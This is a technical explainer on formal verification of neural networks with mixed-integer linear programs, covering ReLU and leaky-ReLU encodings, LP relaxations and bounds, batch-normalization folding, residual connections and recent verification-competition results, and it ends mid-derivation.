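# Encoding max-pooling, residual connections and multi-class output properties in mixed-integer verification of neural networks

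## Verification as a search for a counterexample in a mixed-integer program

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which the property fails. Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, because the set usually contains far too many inputs to try. One method that does both is to encode the network, the input set and the failure of the property as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints, a linear objective and some variables that must be integers. A solver then either finds a point that satisfies every constraint, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists. Most published work applies this method to networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(x, 0). Networks in use also contain max-pooling, residual connections and batch normalization,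 and the properties people care about often involve many classes at once.

### The network, the inputs and the property

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a graph with two main kinds of node. An affine node computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and an activation node applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. A layer with ReLU activations computes h_k = ReLU(W_k·h_(k−1) + b_k), where h_0 is the network's input and the weights W_k and biases b_k are learned in training. Verification takes place after training, so the weights and biases are constants and only the values passing through the layers are unknown.

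A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class. Many classifiers then apply a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but it preserves the order of the logits, so the verifier can leave it out, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

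The allowed inputs usually form a box, which can be described by linear constraints. For an image x̂ with pixel values from 0 to 1, the box contains every image x with x̂_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x̂_i + ε and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for each pixel i. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that the network assigns every image in the box the same class as x̂. Other properties are specific to the application. Albarghouthi gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which should always decide to turn right when an intruder approaches from the left.

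The program encodes the negation of the property, so showing that it is infeasible proves the property. A network is robust around x̂ exactly when no input in the box gives another class a higher logit than the correct one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state robustness in this form, as the infeasibility of a set of constraints. In the field's annual competition, specification files likewise define counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that the specification has no solution (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

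For a single rival class, verification is equivalent to maximizing the margin, the rival's logit minus the correct class's logit, over the box. If the maximum is negative, the rival's logit is lower than the correct class's throughout the box. Otherwise the maximizing input is a counterexample. A tie counts as a failure because linear programs have no strict inequalities. The solver only has to determine whether the maximum is negative, so it can stop before finding the exact value. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A MILP verifier is both, apart from rounding errors.

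### One binary variable per ReLU

Affine layers are linear equations already. The ReLU y = max(x, 0) is not, and it needs a binary variable a, one that may be only 0 or 1, to record which of its two pieces applies. It also needs bounds l and u: proven lower and upper limits on x over the whole input box. When l < 0 < u, the standard encoding is

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

If l = −2 and u = 3, the last two constraints become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a).

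Setting a = 0 gives the flat piece. The third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Then y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth constraint, y ≤ x + 2, already holds because x ≥ −2.

With a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. Since y ≥ 0, this sloping piece applies only when x ≥ 0. The constraint y ≤ 3 always holds because x never exceeds 3. At x = 0, either value of a satisfies the constraints.

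The last two are *big-M constraints*, linear constraints that a binary variable switches off by adding a constant M large enough to make them redundant. Here the constants are 2 and 3. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions, so the encoding neither loses nor adds a pair (x, y), and extends the result unit by unit to the whole network, provided every bound is valid. If u were set to 2 in the example, the constraint y ≤ 2a would remove every input with x above 2, along with any counterexamples among them, and the solver could report a false property as proved. A bound that is too loose only slows the search.

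Bounds can also make the binary variable unnecessary. If l ≥ 0, the unit always outputs x, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Such a unit is *stable* and needs only a linear equation. How much this speeds up verification depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained with a provable robustness bound had on average 121 ReLUs that they could not show to be stable, and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The one trained on adversarial examples had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds. These times depend on the 2017 hardware and solver, but both were the same for the two networks.

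### Relaxation and branching

Solvers handle a MILP by using its *LP relaxation*, the easier linear program obtained by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. In the example above, the relaxed constraints y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a) allow the largest y when a = (x + 2)/5, where both give y ≤ 0.6(x + 2). The relaxation therefore replaces the bent line of the ReLU with a filled triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1.2.

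Every solution of the original program is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxed maximum of the margin is at least the true maximum. If the relaxed maximum is negative, no counterexample exists and the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver uses *branch and bound*. It picks a binary variable, solves one relaxation with that variable at 0 and another with it at 1, discards any case whose relaxation rules out a counterexample, and splits the rest again.

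A network with one input x between −2 and 3 shows the whole procedure. It computes y1 = max(x, 0) and y2 = max(x − 1, 0), and the margin is m = y1 − 2·y2 − 1.5. The true margin is highest at x = 1, where it is −0.5, so the rival class never wins. The relaxation allows y1 = 1.8 and y2 = 0 at that point, which gives m = 0.3, so it doesn't prove the property. Branching on a, the binary variable of y1, gives two cases. If a = 0, y1 is 0 and m is at most −1.5. If a = 1, y1 equals x and m is at most −0.5. Both bounds are negative, so the property is proved after three linear programs, one for the original relaxation and one for each case.

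Suppose the bounds for y1 had been −10 and 10, which are valid but loose. The relaxation would then allow y1 = 5.5 at x = 1, and the first bound on the margin would be 4 instead of 0.3. One split would still settle this toy problem, but with n unstable units there are up to 2^n cases, and a looser relaxation rules out fewer of them early. Deciding such questions exactly is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. MILP solvers have nonetheless become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware combined, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026).

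The binary variable for y2 in the toy network is unnecessary. Because y2 enters the margin with a negative weight, maximization pushes it down onto y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ x − 1, and those two constraints are exact without a binary variable. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) turn this kind of observation into a general encoding that halves the number of binary variables for the last layer of ReLUs. They also prove that, unless P = NP, earlier layers admit no such reduction. Their encoding cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared with the standard one, which uses one binary variable per unstable ReLU.

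### Where the bounds come from

Interval arithmetic is the source of bounds that takes the least computation. It bounds a weighted sum from above by taking the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight; for a lower bound, it does the reverse. In the toy network, y1 lies between 0 and 3 and y2 between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the margin between −5.5 and 1.5. The upper end requires y1 = 3 and y2 = 0, but no input produces both, since x = 3 makes y2 equal to 2. Interval arithmetic ignores such links between units, so its bounds get looser with every layer. It is exact only for the weighted sums of the first layer, because the coordinates of a box vary independently.

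Linear programming gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it keeps many of the dependencies between units that interval arithmetic ignores. The verifier maximizes and then minimizes the quantity being bounded over the LP relaxation of all the preceding layers. For the toy margin, this gives the upper bound of 0.3 found above, compared with 1.5 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of −0.5. This method requires solving two linear programs for every unit. Tjeng and colleagues therefore ran interval arithmetic first and used linear programs only for units whose sign it had not determined, which cut the mean time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds.

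In the same paper, Tjeng and colleagues tested how much tighter bounds speed up the search. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the small box around each test image, leaving the network and the question unchanged, the mean number of search nodes rose from 1.9 to 650 and the mean time from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

Verifiers now have faster ways to get good bounds. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and uses them in its own branch-and-bound search. According to its developers' description in the competition report, it still uses a mixed-integer formulation with these tighter bounds for smaller networks.

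### Sharp and ideal formulations

Two encodings can describe the same set exactly and still have very different relaxations. For the ReLU on the interval from x = −2 to x = 3, the tightest possible linear relaxation is the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). This triangle is the *convex hull* of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. A formulation is *sharp* if its LP relaxation, projected onto the original variables x and y, is exactly this hull.

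An *ideal* formulation meets a stricter condition, that every corner point of the LP relaxation gives the binary variables the value 0 or 1. With a added to the picture as a third axis, the big-M constraints enclose a tetrahedron whose corners (x, y, a) are (−2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 1). The formulation is ideal because a is 0 or 1 at all four corners.

Every ideal formulation is sharp, but the converse is false. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (Vielma, 2012) gives a three-piece function whose textbook formulation is sharp but not ideal. Minimizing over its relaxation can return the correct minimum with two of the binary variables at one half. Because these values are fractional, the solver may branch unnecessarily.

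Both terms are relative to the set being modelled. The big-M formulation of a ReLU is ideal when its input x is a single variable with bounds l and u. In a network, x is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own bounds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same constraints are then no longer sharp. Its example is y = max(x1 + x2 − 1.5, 0) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the convex hull contains only y = 0, while the big-M relaxation also accepts y = 0.25. Combining ideal formulations of individual ReLUs also does not guarantee an ideal formulation of the network. Each ReLU in the toy network had an ideal formulation, but the relaxation of the two together still overshot the true margin by 0.8.

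### What needs a binary variable

Affine layers need no binary variables. Fully connected, convolutional and average-pooling layers are all affine, as are residual connections and, after training, batch normalization. In a residual connection, bounding the sum of the two branches takes some care.

Activation functions with two linear pieces need one binary variable for each unstable unit. The ReLU is the standard example. The leaky ReLU also has two pieces, but replaces the ReLU's flat piece with a gentle slope.

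A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, often four or nine. Similarly, the predicted class is the one with the largest logit, so a ten-class classifier can mistake an input for any of nine other classes. In both cases, the usual encoding gives each alternative its own binary variable, called a selector, and requires the selectors to sum to 1.

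## Residual connections and batch normalization

Deep image classifiers usually contain both residual connections and batch normalization. A residual connection adds the values entering a group of layers to the values leaving it. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each value, which makes deep networks easier to train. After training, both operations are affine, as Tjeng and colleagues note, so they enter the program as linear equations and need no binary variables. They can still add binary variables indirectly by changing the bounds of the ReLUs that follow.

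### Encoding a residual block

A residual block computes y = h + F(h), where h is the vector of values entering the block and F is a short stack of layers. The direct path from h to the addition is the shortcut, or skip connection. If F consists of two affine layers with ReLUs between them, the block becomes

- z = W1·h + b1
- r = max(z, 0), with the usual four constraints for each unstable unit
- y = W2·r + b2 + h

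The last line is a linear equation, and the only binary variables are those of the ReLUs inside F. When F's output differs in size from h, the shortcut usually multiplies h by its own matrix, which keeps the equation linear. Many networks apply another ReLU after the addition, and this ReLU is encoded in the standard way with y as its input.

The h in the first and last lines must be the same variables. If the encoder instead gave the shortcut a copy h′ with the same bounds as h but no equation linking the two, everything the real network can do would still satisfy the constraints, so any proof would remain valid. But the constraints would also allow the two paths to start from different values, so the solver could return a counterexample that the network cannot produce.

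Because shortcuts need no binary variables, benchmark designers also use them to help express properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark for an aircraft-taxiing controller whose output should stay close to a linear function of its input. The specification format made it hard to relate inputs to outputs, so the designers added a shortcut that copies the inputs into the output layer.

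### Folding batch normalization into a layer

During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance of a unit's values over a small batch of examples. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β. After training, the mean μ and the variance σ² are constants. They are moving averages of the batch statistics seen in training, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021). The operation is then

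z = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Collecting the constants gives z = c·x + d, with

c = γ/√(σ² + ε) and d = β − c·μ.

For example, let γ = 2, √(σ² + ε) = 0.2, μ = 0.3 and β = −1. Then c = 2/0.2 = 10 and d = −1 − 10 × 0.3 = −4, so the whole operation is z = 10x − 4.

The value x usually comes from an affine layer, x = w·h + b. Substituting this into z = c·x + d gives

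z = (c·w)·h + (c·b + d).

This is also an affine layer, with weights c·w and bias c·b + d, so the network no longer needs a separate normalization layer. Engineers call this folding and use it mainly to make networks run faster. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives the same formulas for that purpose. If the layer before the normalization computes x = 0.5h1 − 0.2h2 + 0.1, the folded layer computes z = 5h1 − 2h2 − 3. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel share the same c and d, so folding multiplies each filter by a single number and the result is still a convolution.

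A verifier can also keep z = c·x + d as a separate equation. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) does this for networks with two-valued weights. The separate and folded versions have the same solutions and the same LP relaxation, because the equation determines z exactly from x. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for both. Folding saves one variable and one equation per unit, though a solver would normally eliminate them in preprocessing.

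*To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) writes the batch normalization denominator as σ + ε instead of √(σ² + ε). For σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, these are 0.011 and about 0.033, so the resulting scales differ by a factor of about three. A verifier has to use the same formula as the software that runs the network, or it may prove a property of a different function.

The same problem arises if someone exports the network in training mode. The mean and variance then come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images processed with it. Batch normalization also divides by a quantity computed from the inputs, and this division is not piecewise linear. Verification therefore needs the network in evaluation mode, with its statistics frozen. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), which uses a MILP to shrink networks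 without changing their outputs, likewise runs the solver only after training.

Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, does not become affine after training because it computes the mean and variance from the input being classified, and these change as the input varies within the box. Ladner and colleagues report that the vision-transformer benchmark in the annual competition uses batch normalization instead.

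### Normalization after an addition or before a max-pool

If batch normalization follows the addition in a residual block, it computes z = c·(h + F(h)) + d. Folding c into the last layer of F would rescale F(h) but not the shortcut. The shortcut would have to carry c·h, while the first layer of F still takes h as input.

Yvinec and colleagues solve this by rescaling every affine layer that feeds the sum and undoing the change in any other layer that reads the same values. Their condition for this to work is that, in at least one direction from the normalization, backwards or forwards, every path through operations such as additions ends at a layer whose weights can absorb the change, not at an activation function. On a 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, their method cut running time by 51%, compared with 43% for folding only in the simple sequential parts of the network. A MILP does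 not depend on this condition, because it can encode y = h + F(h) and z = c·y + d as two equations wherever the normalization sits.

Normalization sometimes comes before an affine layer instead of after one. If that layer computes v = W·z + b, we can fold the normalization into it by substituting z = c·x + d for each unit, which multiplies each column of W by that unit's c and changes the bias to W·d + b. With zero-padded convolutions, the folded layer would be wrong near the image border, because the network adds the zeros after normalizing and the shift d does not apply to them.

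Max-pooling requires attention to the sign of c. When the order is convolution, normalization, max-pool, folding the normalization back into the convolution is always correct. Moving it past the max-pool is correct only if c is not negative. Take two inputs, 0.2 and 0.5. With z = 10x − 4 they become −2 and 1, and the maximum, 1, comes from the larger input, so taking the maximum first gives the same answer. If γ were −2 instead of 2, the normalization would be z = −10x + 2. The inputs would become 0 and −3, and the maximum, 0, would come from the smaller input. A negative scale turns the maximum into a minimum:

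max(c·x1 + d, c·x2 + d) = c·min(x1, x2) + d when c < 0.

Training can make γ negative, so this case occurs. Yvinec and colleagues group pooling with additions and concatenations, so their procedure carries a scale and shift through pooling layers. This is always safe for average-pooling, but an implementation should first check the sign of γ for max-pooling.

### How large scales affect bounds

If x lies between l and u, then c·x + d lies between c·l + d and c·u + d, with the two ends swapped when c is negative. For x between −0.1 and 0.9, the example z = 10x − 4 ranges from −5 to 5. A ReLU applied to z then has two big-M constants of 5, even though x varies by only 1.

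A large scale does not by itself make the relaxation worse. The ReLU's triangle becomes ten times larger in both directions, but if the next layer's weights are ten times smaller, the bound on the margin stays the same. However, the scale multiplies any error already in the bounds. If a loose method had put the upper limit of x at 1.0 instead of 0.9, the upper limit of z would be 6 instead of 5. Large constants also make a solver's rounding errors more dangerous.

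Channels whose values hardly varied during training have the largest scales, because their σ² is close to zero. The constant ε limits how large these scales can get. With ε = 0.001, the denominator is at least about 0.032, so the magnitude of c is at most about 32 times that of γ.

### When both branches depend on the same values

A residual connection makes bounds harder to compute because its two branches depend on the same input. A simple example is y = x − max(x, 0) for x between −1 and 1. Here y equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is [−1, 0].

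Interval arithmetic bounds the branches separately. The shortcut x lies in [−1, 1] and max(x, 0) lies in [0, 1], so the computed range for y = x − max(x, 0) is [−2, 1]. Reaching −2 would require x = −1 in one branch and x = 1 in the other.

The LP relaxation uses the same x in both terms of y = x − r, where r is the ReLU's output. Its constraints are r ≥ 0, r ≥ x and r ≤ (x + 1)/2. Since r ≥ x, y is at most 0. Since r ≤ (x + 1)/2, y is at least (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. The relaxation therefore gives exactly [−1, 0] as the range of y. At x = 0 it still allows any y from −0.5 to 0, where the network outputs only 0, but in this example that does not widen the range.

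Suppose another ReLU follows the addition. Its true input range is [−1, 0], so it always outputs 0 and needs no binary variable, but with the bounds [−2, 1] the verifier has to treat it as unstable and add one. Batch normalization can widen the gap. If it applies 10y − 4 to the sum before the ReLU, the true range is [−14, −4], but interval arithmetic gives [−24, 6], so the verifier again has to treat the unit as unstable.

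The problem appears when the branches partly cancel. For y = x + max(x, 0), both branches increase with x, so interval arithmetic gives the correct range, [−1, 2]. With cancellation, the error can grow from block to block. For example, an artificial block with F(h) = −h/2 gives y = h/2. Starting from [−1, 1], eight such blocks shrink the true range to about ±0.004, but interval arithmetic adds the widths of the two branches at each block and ends at about ±25.6.

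Tjeng and colleagues describe a general way to trade tightness of the bounds for computation time. They treat the network as a graph, choose a set of variables whose bounds they already have, assume that these vary independently, and ignore everything before them. In interval arithmetic, this set contains only the immediate inputs of the quantity being bounded. For a residual sum, those inputs are the outputs of the two branches, which are not independent. Choosing h instead would keep the branches linked while still ignoring all earlier blocks. At the other extreme, the verifier can keep the whole graph and all its binary variables and solve a MILP for each bound. That can take exponential time, but the solver can stop early and still return a valid bound.

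Faster methods also keep part of the dependence. A zonotope represents each value as a weighted sum of shared error terms, so terms common to both branches can cancel. In the example, the standard zonotope relaxation of the ReLU gives [−1, 0.5], which is tighter than the interval arithmetic bound but looser than the LP bound.

Linear bound propagation replaces the ReLU with two linear limits, r ≤ (x + 1)/2 and r ≥ α·x, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lower limit from x gives y ≤ (1 − α)·x. The upper bound on y is therefore 1 when α = 0, the same as with interval arithmetic, and 0 when α = 1, which is exact. The lower bound is −1 for every α. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to slopes like this one, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds.

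### An early result on a large residual network

The 2019 version of the paper by Tjeng and colleagues includes results for one residual network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. It had 107,496 ReLUs, making it several orders of magnitude larger than any network that a complete verifier had handled before. For verification, each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its full range.

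On average, only about 1,906 of the ReLUs were possibly unstable. Another 96,122 were always active and 9,468 always inactive, so about 98% of the units behaved linearly within a typical box. Verification took an average of 15.23 seconds per image on eight processor cores. The solver explored a mean of 41.38 search nodes, but the distribution was very uneven. The median was zero, 90% of images needed at most one, and the hardest needed 5,022. Only 0.31% of the images reached the 20-minute time limit.

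These results depended heavily on how the network was trained. Training minimized an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the box, computed from a linear relaxation of the network. The relaxation is exact for stable ReLUs and loose for unstable ones, so training can lower the bound by making units stable. Tjeng and colleagues also believe that training for robustness tends to make units stable. In a digit classifier trained for perturbations of up to 0.1, they found that the number of unstable units rose sharply once the perturbation exceeded 0.102. This suggests that training had stabilized the units for the box it used and not much beyond it.

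The training also made the classifier so inaccurate that it misclassified 72.93% of the test images before any perturbation. These images are their own counterexamples, so much of the test set may have needed little search, and the mean time is probably lower than it would be for correctly classified images alone. With perturbations allowed, Tjeng and colleagues showed that the error rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The best earlier bounds were 76.52%, from a gradient-based attack, and 78.52%, from an incomplete verifier. The network was thus provably robust on only about 22% of the test images.

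This encoding is still in use. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on it to verify several boxes together.

### Residual networks in 2025 and 2026

Residual networks quickly became standard test cases in the annual neural network verification competition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first edition, in 2020, had none. The 2021 edition had one residual benchmark, based on CIFAR-10, and the 2022 edition added networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Over the same period, the leading teams moved from CPUs to GPUs, which can bound many subproblems of a branch-and-bound search at once.

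The 2025 and 2026 competitions both used three residual networks from the 2022 edition, two for CIFAR-100 and one for TinyImageNet. Each has eight residual blocks, 17 or 19 convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. All three use batch normalization throughout. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image.

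The organizers of the benchmark removed the images that basic linear bound propagation could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. They kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. The 2026 results for 200 CIFAR-100 images, from Ladner and colleagues, include the following:

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved | Approach |
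|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 | linear bound propagation, branch and bound, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 42 | bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 63 | conflict learning from SAT solvers, with bounds on the network |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 78 | linear bound propagation, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 81 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
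| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 | attack, then bound propagation without branching |

None of these tools was penalized for a wrong answer on this benchmark. The best one solved 80% of the images. Five of the six found the same number of counterexamples, so the tools differ almost entirely in how many proofs they completed. SuperSimple, which its developer built as a minimal baseline, completed no proofs. This is consistent with the easy images having been removed and suggests that the rest require branching. However, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so slower hardware may also have contributed.

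Vibecheck finished second overall in 2026, although its two developers built it in about two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Both competition reports conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Since α,β-CROWN uses its mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks, its proofs for these large residual networks probably came from its own branch-and-bound search.

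Small residual networks are much easier to verify. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition checks safety certificates for control systems, using networks with residual connections and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Its input sets cover the system's entire bounded state space instead of a small box around one example, but they have just two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

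## Leaky ReLU and other activations with few pieces

The ReLU is not the only activation function with few linear pieces. The leaky ReLU computes

y = max(αv, v), with 0 < α < 1,

where v is the unit's input and α is usually small, such as 0.01. Positive inputs pass through unchanged, and negative inputs shrink by the factor α instead of becoming 0. A plain ReLU whose input is negative on every training example has a gradient of zero and stops learning. Many networks use the leaky ReLU to avoid this "dead neuron" problem, according to *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023).

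### Four constraints and one binary variable

Given bounds l < 0 < u on v and a binary variable z, the encoding is

- y ≥ v
- y ≥ αv
- y ≤ v − (1 − α)·l·(1 − z)
- y ≤ αv + (1 − α)·u·z

For l = −2, u = 3 and α = 0.1, the two upper limits are y ≤ v + 1.8(1 − z) and y ≤ 0.1v + 2.7z.

If z = 0, the last constraint becomes y ≤ αv, which together with y ≥ αv gives y = αv. Since y must also be at least v, this is possible only for v ≤ 0. The other upper limit then reduces to v ≥ l, which always holds.

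If z = 1, the constraints y ≤ v and y ≥ v give y = v, and y ≥ αv then requires v ≥ 0. The last constraint reduces to v ≤ u. As with the ReLU, z can take either value at v = 0.

An unstable leaky ReLU takes one binary variable and four constraints. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports the same numbers for a plain ReLU. The two activations are also stable under the same conditions.

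Setting α = 0 turns the four constraints into those of the plain ReLU. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, use this to cover both activations with one encoding. They train controllers for simulated robots such as quadrotor drones. To prove that a robot reaches its goal state, they train its controller together with a Lyapunov function, which must be positive everywhere except at the goal and decrease over time. A MILP either proves that these conditions hold over a region of states or returns the state that violates them most.

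### A ReLU with a shortcut

The same encoding follows from the identity

leaky(v) = αv + (1 − α)·max(v, 0).

A leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs can be written as αv + (1 − α)max(0, v), which equals v for positive v and αv for negative v. It is therefore a scaled ReLU with a scaled linear shortcut around it.

Let r = max(v, 0), with the usual constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·z and r ≤ v − l(1 − z). Multiplying each constraint by 1 − α and adding αv to both sides gives the four leaky constraints. For example, r ≤ u·z becomes y ≤ αv + (1 − α)·u·z. This step is reversible and does not change z, so the leaky encoding is ideal whenever the ReLU encoding is, such as when v is a single variable with bounds l and u.

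### What the small slope gains and loses

For l = −2, u = 3 and α = 0.1, the LP relaxation is a triangle with corners (−2, −0.2), (0, 0) and (3, 3). At v = 0, where the true output is 0, it allows any y up to 1.08, compared with 1.2 for the ReLU. This is the largest gap above the function, and in general it equals

(1 − α)·u·(−l)/(u − l).

The factor 1 − α appears because the relaxation is exact for the shortcut αv and loose only for the scaled ReLU. With α = 0.01, the gap is just 1% smaller than for the ReLU.

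The drawback is that the encoder can no longer delete units that are stable on the negative side. A ReLU with u ≤ 0 always outputs 0, so the encoder can delete it along with all its connections to the next layer. A leaky ReLU with u ≤ 0 outputs y = αv. It needs no binary variable, but later layers still depend on its value. The solver can substitute αv for y, but later layers then depend on the unit's inputs instead. If Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had used leaky ReLUs, none of its thousands of inactive units could have been deleted.

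The small negative outputs of leaky ReLUs also widen bounds. Suppose a unit takes input from 500 leaky ReLUs, each with weight 0.1, whose own inputs all lie between −2 and −1. With α = 0.1, each output varies by up to 0.1, so interval arithmetic adds 500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 to the width of the unit's range. Plain ReLUs would add nothing. The extra width can make the unit unstable, so that it requires a binary variable, and this can easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly smaller triangle.

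If every unit in a ReLU layer is stable, the whole layer is affine and can be merged into the next one, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. The same simplification works for a leaky ReLU layer.

### Ideal constraints for a weighted sum

As with the ReLU, the four constraints are no longer sharp when v = w·x + b is a weighted sum of several inputs x_i. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong convex relaxations and mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, the longer version of their paper on strong formulations, make them ideal by adding one inequality for every subset I of the inputs. Let p_i be the bound of x_i that makes w_i·x_i smallest and q_i the bound that makes it largest. Using the shortcut identity, we can write their inequality as

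y ≤ α(w·x + b) + (1 − α)·R_I,

where

R_I = Σ_(i in I) w_i·(x_i − p_i(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_(i not in I) w_i·q_i)·z.

R_I is the corresponding upper limit for a plain ReLU. If I contains all the inputs or none of them, the inequality is one of the two big-M constraints. Anderson and colleagues derive the result from their general theory for a maximum of affine functions, which applies because a leaky ReLU is the maximum of αv and v.

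Take the earlier example, v = x1 + x2 − 1.5 with both inputs between 0 and 1, now with α = 0.1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the true output is −0.05, but the big-M relaxation accepts values up to 0.175, with z = 0.5. The inequality for I = {2} is

y ≤ 0.1(x1 + x2 − 1.5) + 0.9(x2 − 0.5z).

At this input it becomes y ≤ −0.05 − 0.45z. Since y ≥ αv = −0.05, z must be 0 and y must be exactly −0.05.

A unit with 100 inputs has 2^100 of these inequalities, so the solver cannot list them all. It starts with the big-M constraints, solves the relaxation and adds an inequality only if the solution violates it. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs, because each input affects R_I independently, as Anderson and colleagues show for the plain ReLU. For each input, the solver compares w_i·(x_i − p_i(1 − z)) with w_i·q_i·z and puts i in I if the first number is smaller. In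 the example, the two numbers are 1 and 0.5 for x1, and 0 and 0.5 for x2, so I = {2}, which gives the inequality used above.

### Slopes above 1 and below 0

Some networks learn α during training, and it can end up outside the range from 0 to 1. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines the leaky ReLU for any α ≥ 0 as αv when v ≤ 0 and v when v > 0. If α exceeds 1, this function is min(αv, v), not max(αv, v). With α = 2, for instance, an input of −1 gives −2. The encoding keeps the same coefficients but reverses all four inequalities:

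- y ≤ v
- y ≤ αv
- y ≥ v − (1 − α)·l·(1 − z)
- y ≥ αv + (1 − α)·u·z

The relaxation gap now lies below the function, and its size is α − 1 times that of the ReLU.

Forgetting to reverse the inequalities can make the program infeasible, and the verifier would then report any property as proved. For example, with α = 2, l = −2 and u = 3, the original constraints for z = 0 require both y ≥ v and y ≤ v − 2. For z = 1 they require y = v, v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 3. No input satisfies either set.

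If the software instead computes max(αv, v) for every α, then α > 1 multiplies positive inputs by α and leaves negative ones unchanged. The two definitions agree only for α ≤ 1, so anyone encoding the network has to check which one it uses.

Negative slopes need no such change. For α < 0 the function is V-shaped and still equals max(αv, v), and the argument for the original constraints relied only on 1 − α being positive. The absolute value |v| is the case α = −1:

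- y ≥ v
- y ≥ −v
- y ≤ v − 2l(1 − z)
- y ≤ −v + 2u·z

The absolute value |v| has two pieces and needs one binary variable. For bounds l = −2 and u = 3 on v, the gap between the upper bound of its linear relaxation and the function at v = 0 is 2.4, twice that of the ReLU. Writing |v| as max(v, 0) + max(−v, 0) and encoding each ReLU separately gives the same relaxation but uses two binary variables.

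Dai and colleagues use these constraints because their Lyapunov function includes a sum of absolute values. To check that the function is positive, they maximize an expression in which the absolute values have a negative total weight. Like y2 in the earlier toy network, these absolute values would therefore need no binary variables in this check. The check that the function decreases does need binary variables, because the absolute values at the next time step have a positive weight in it.

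The shortcut identity avoids having to think about signs. A continuous function that has slope β up to a bend at p, slope γ after it, and value c at the bend equals

c + β(v − p) + (γ − β)·max(v − p, 0).

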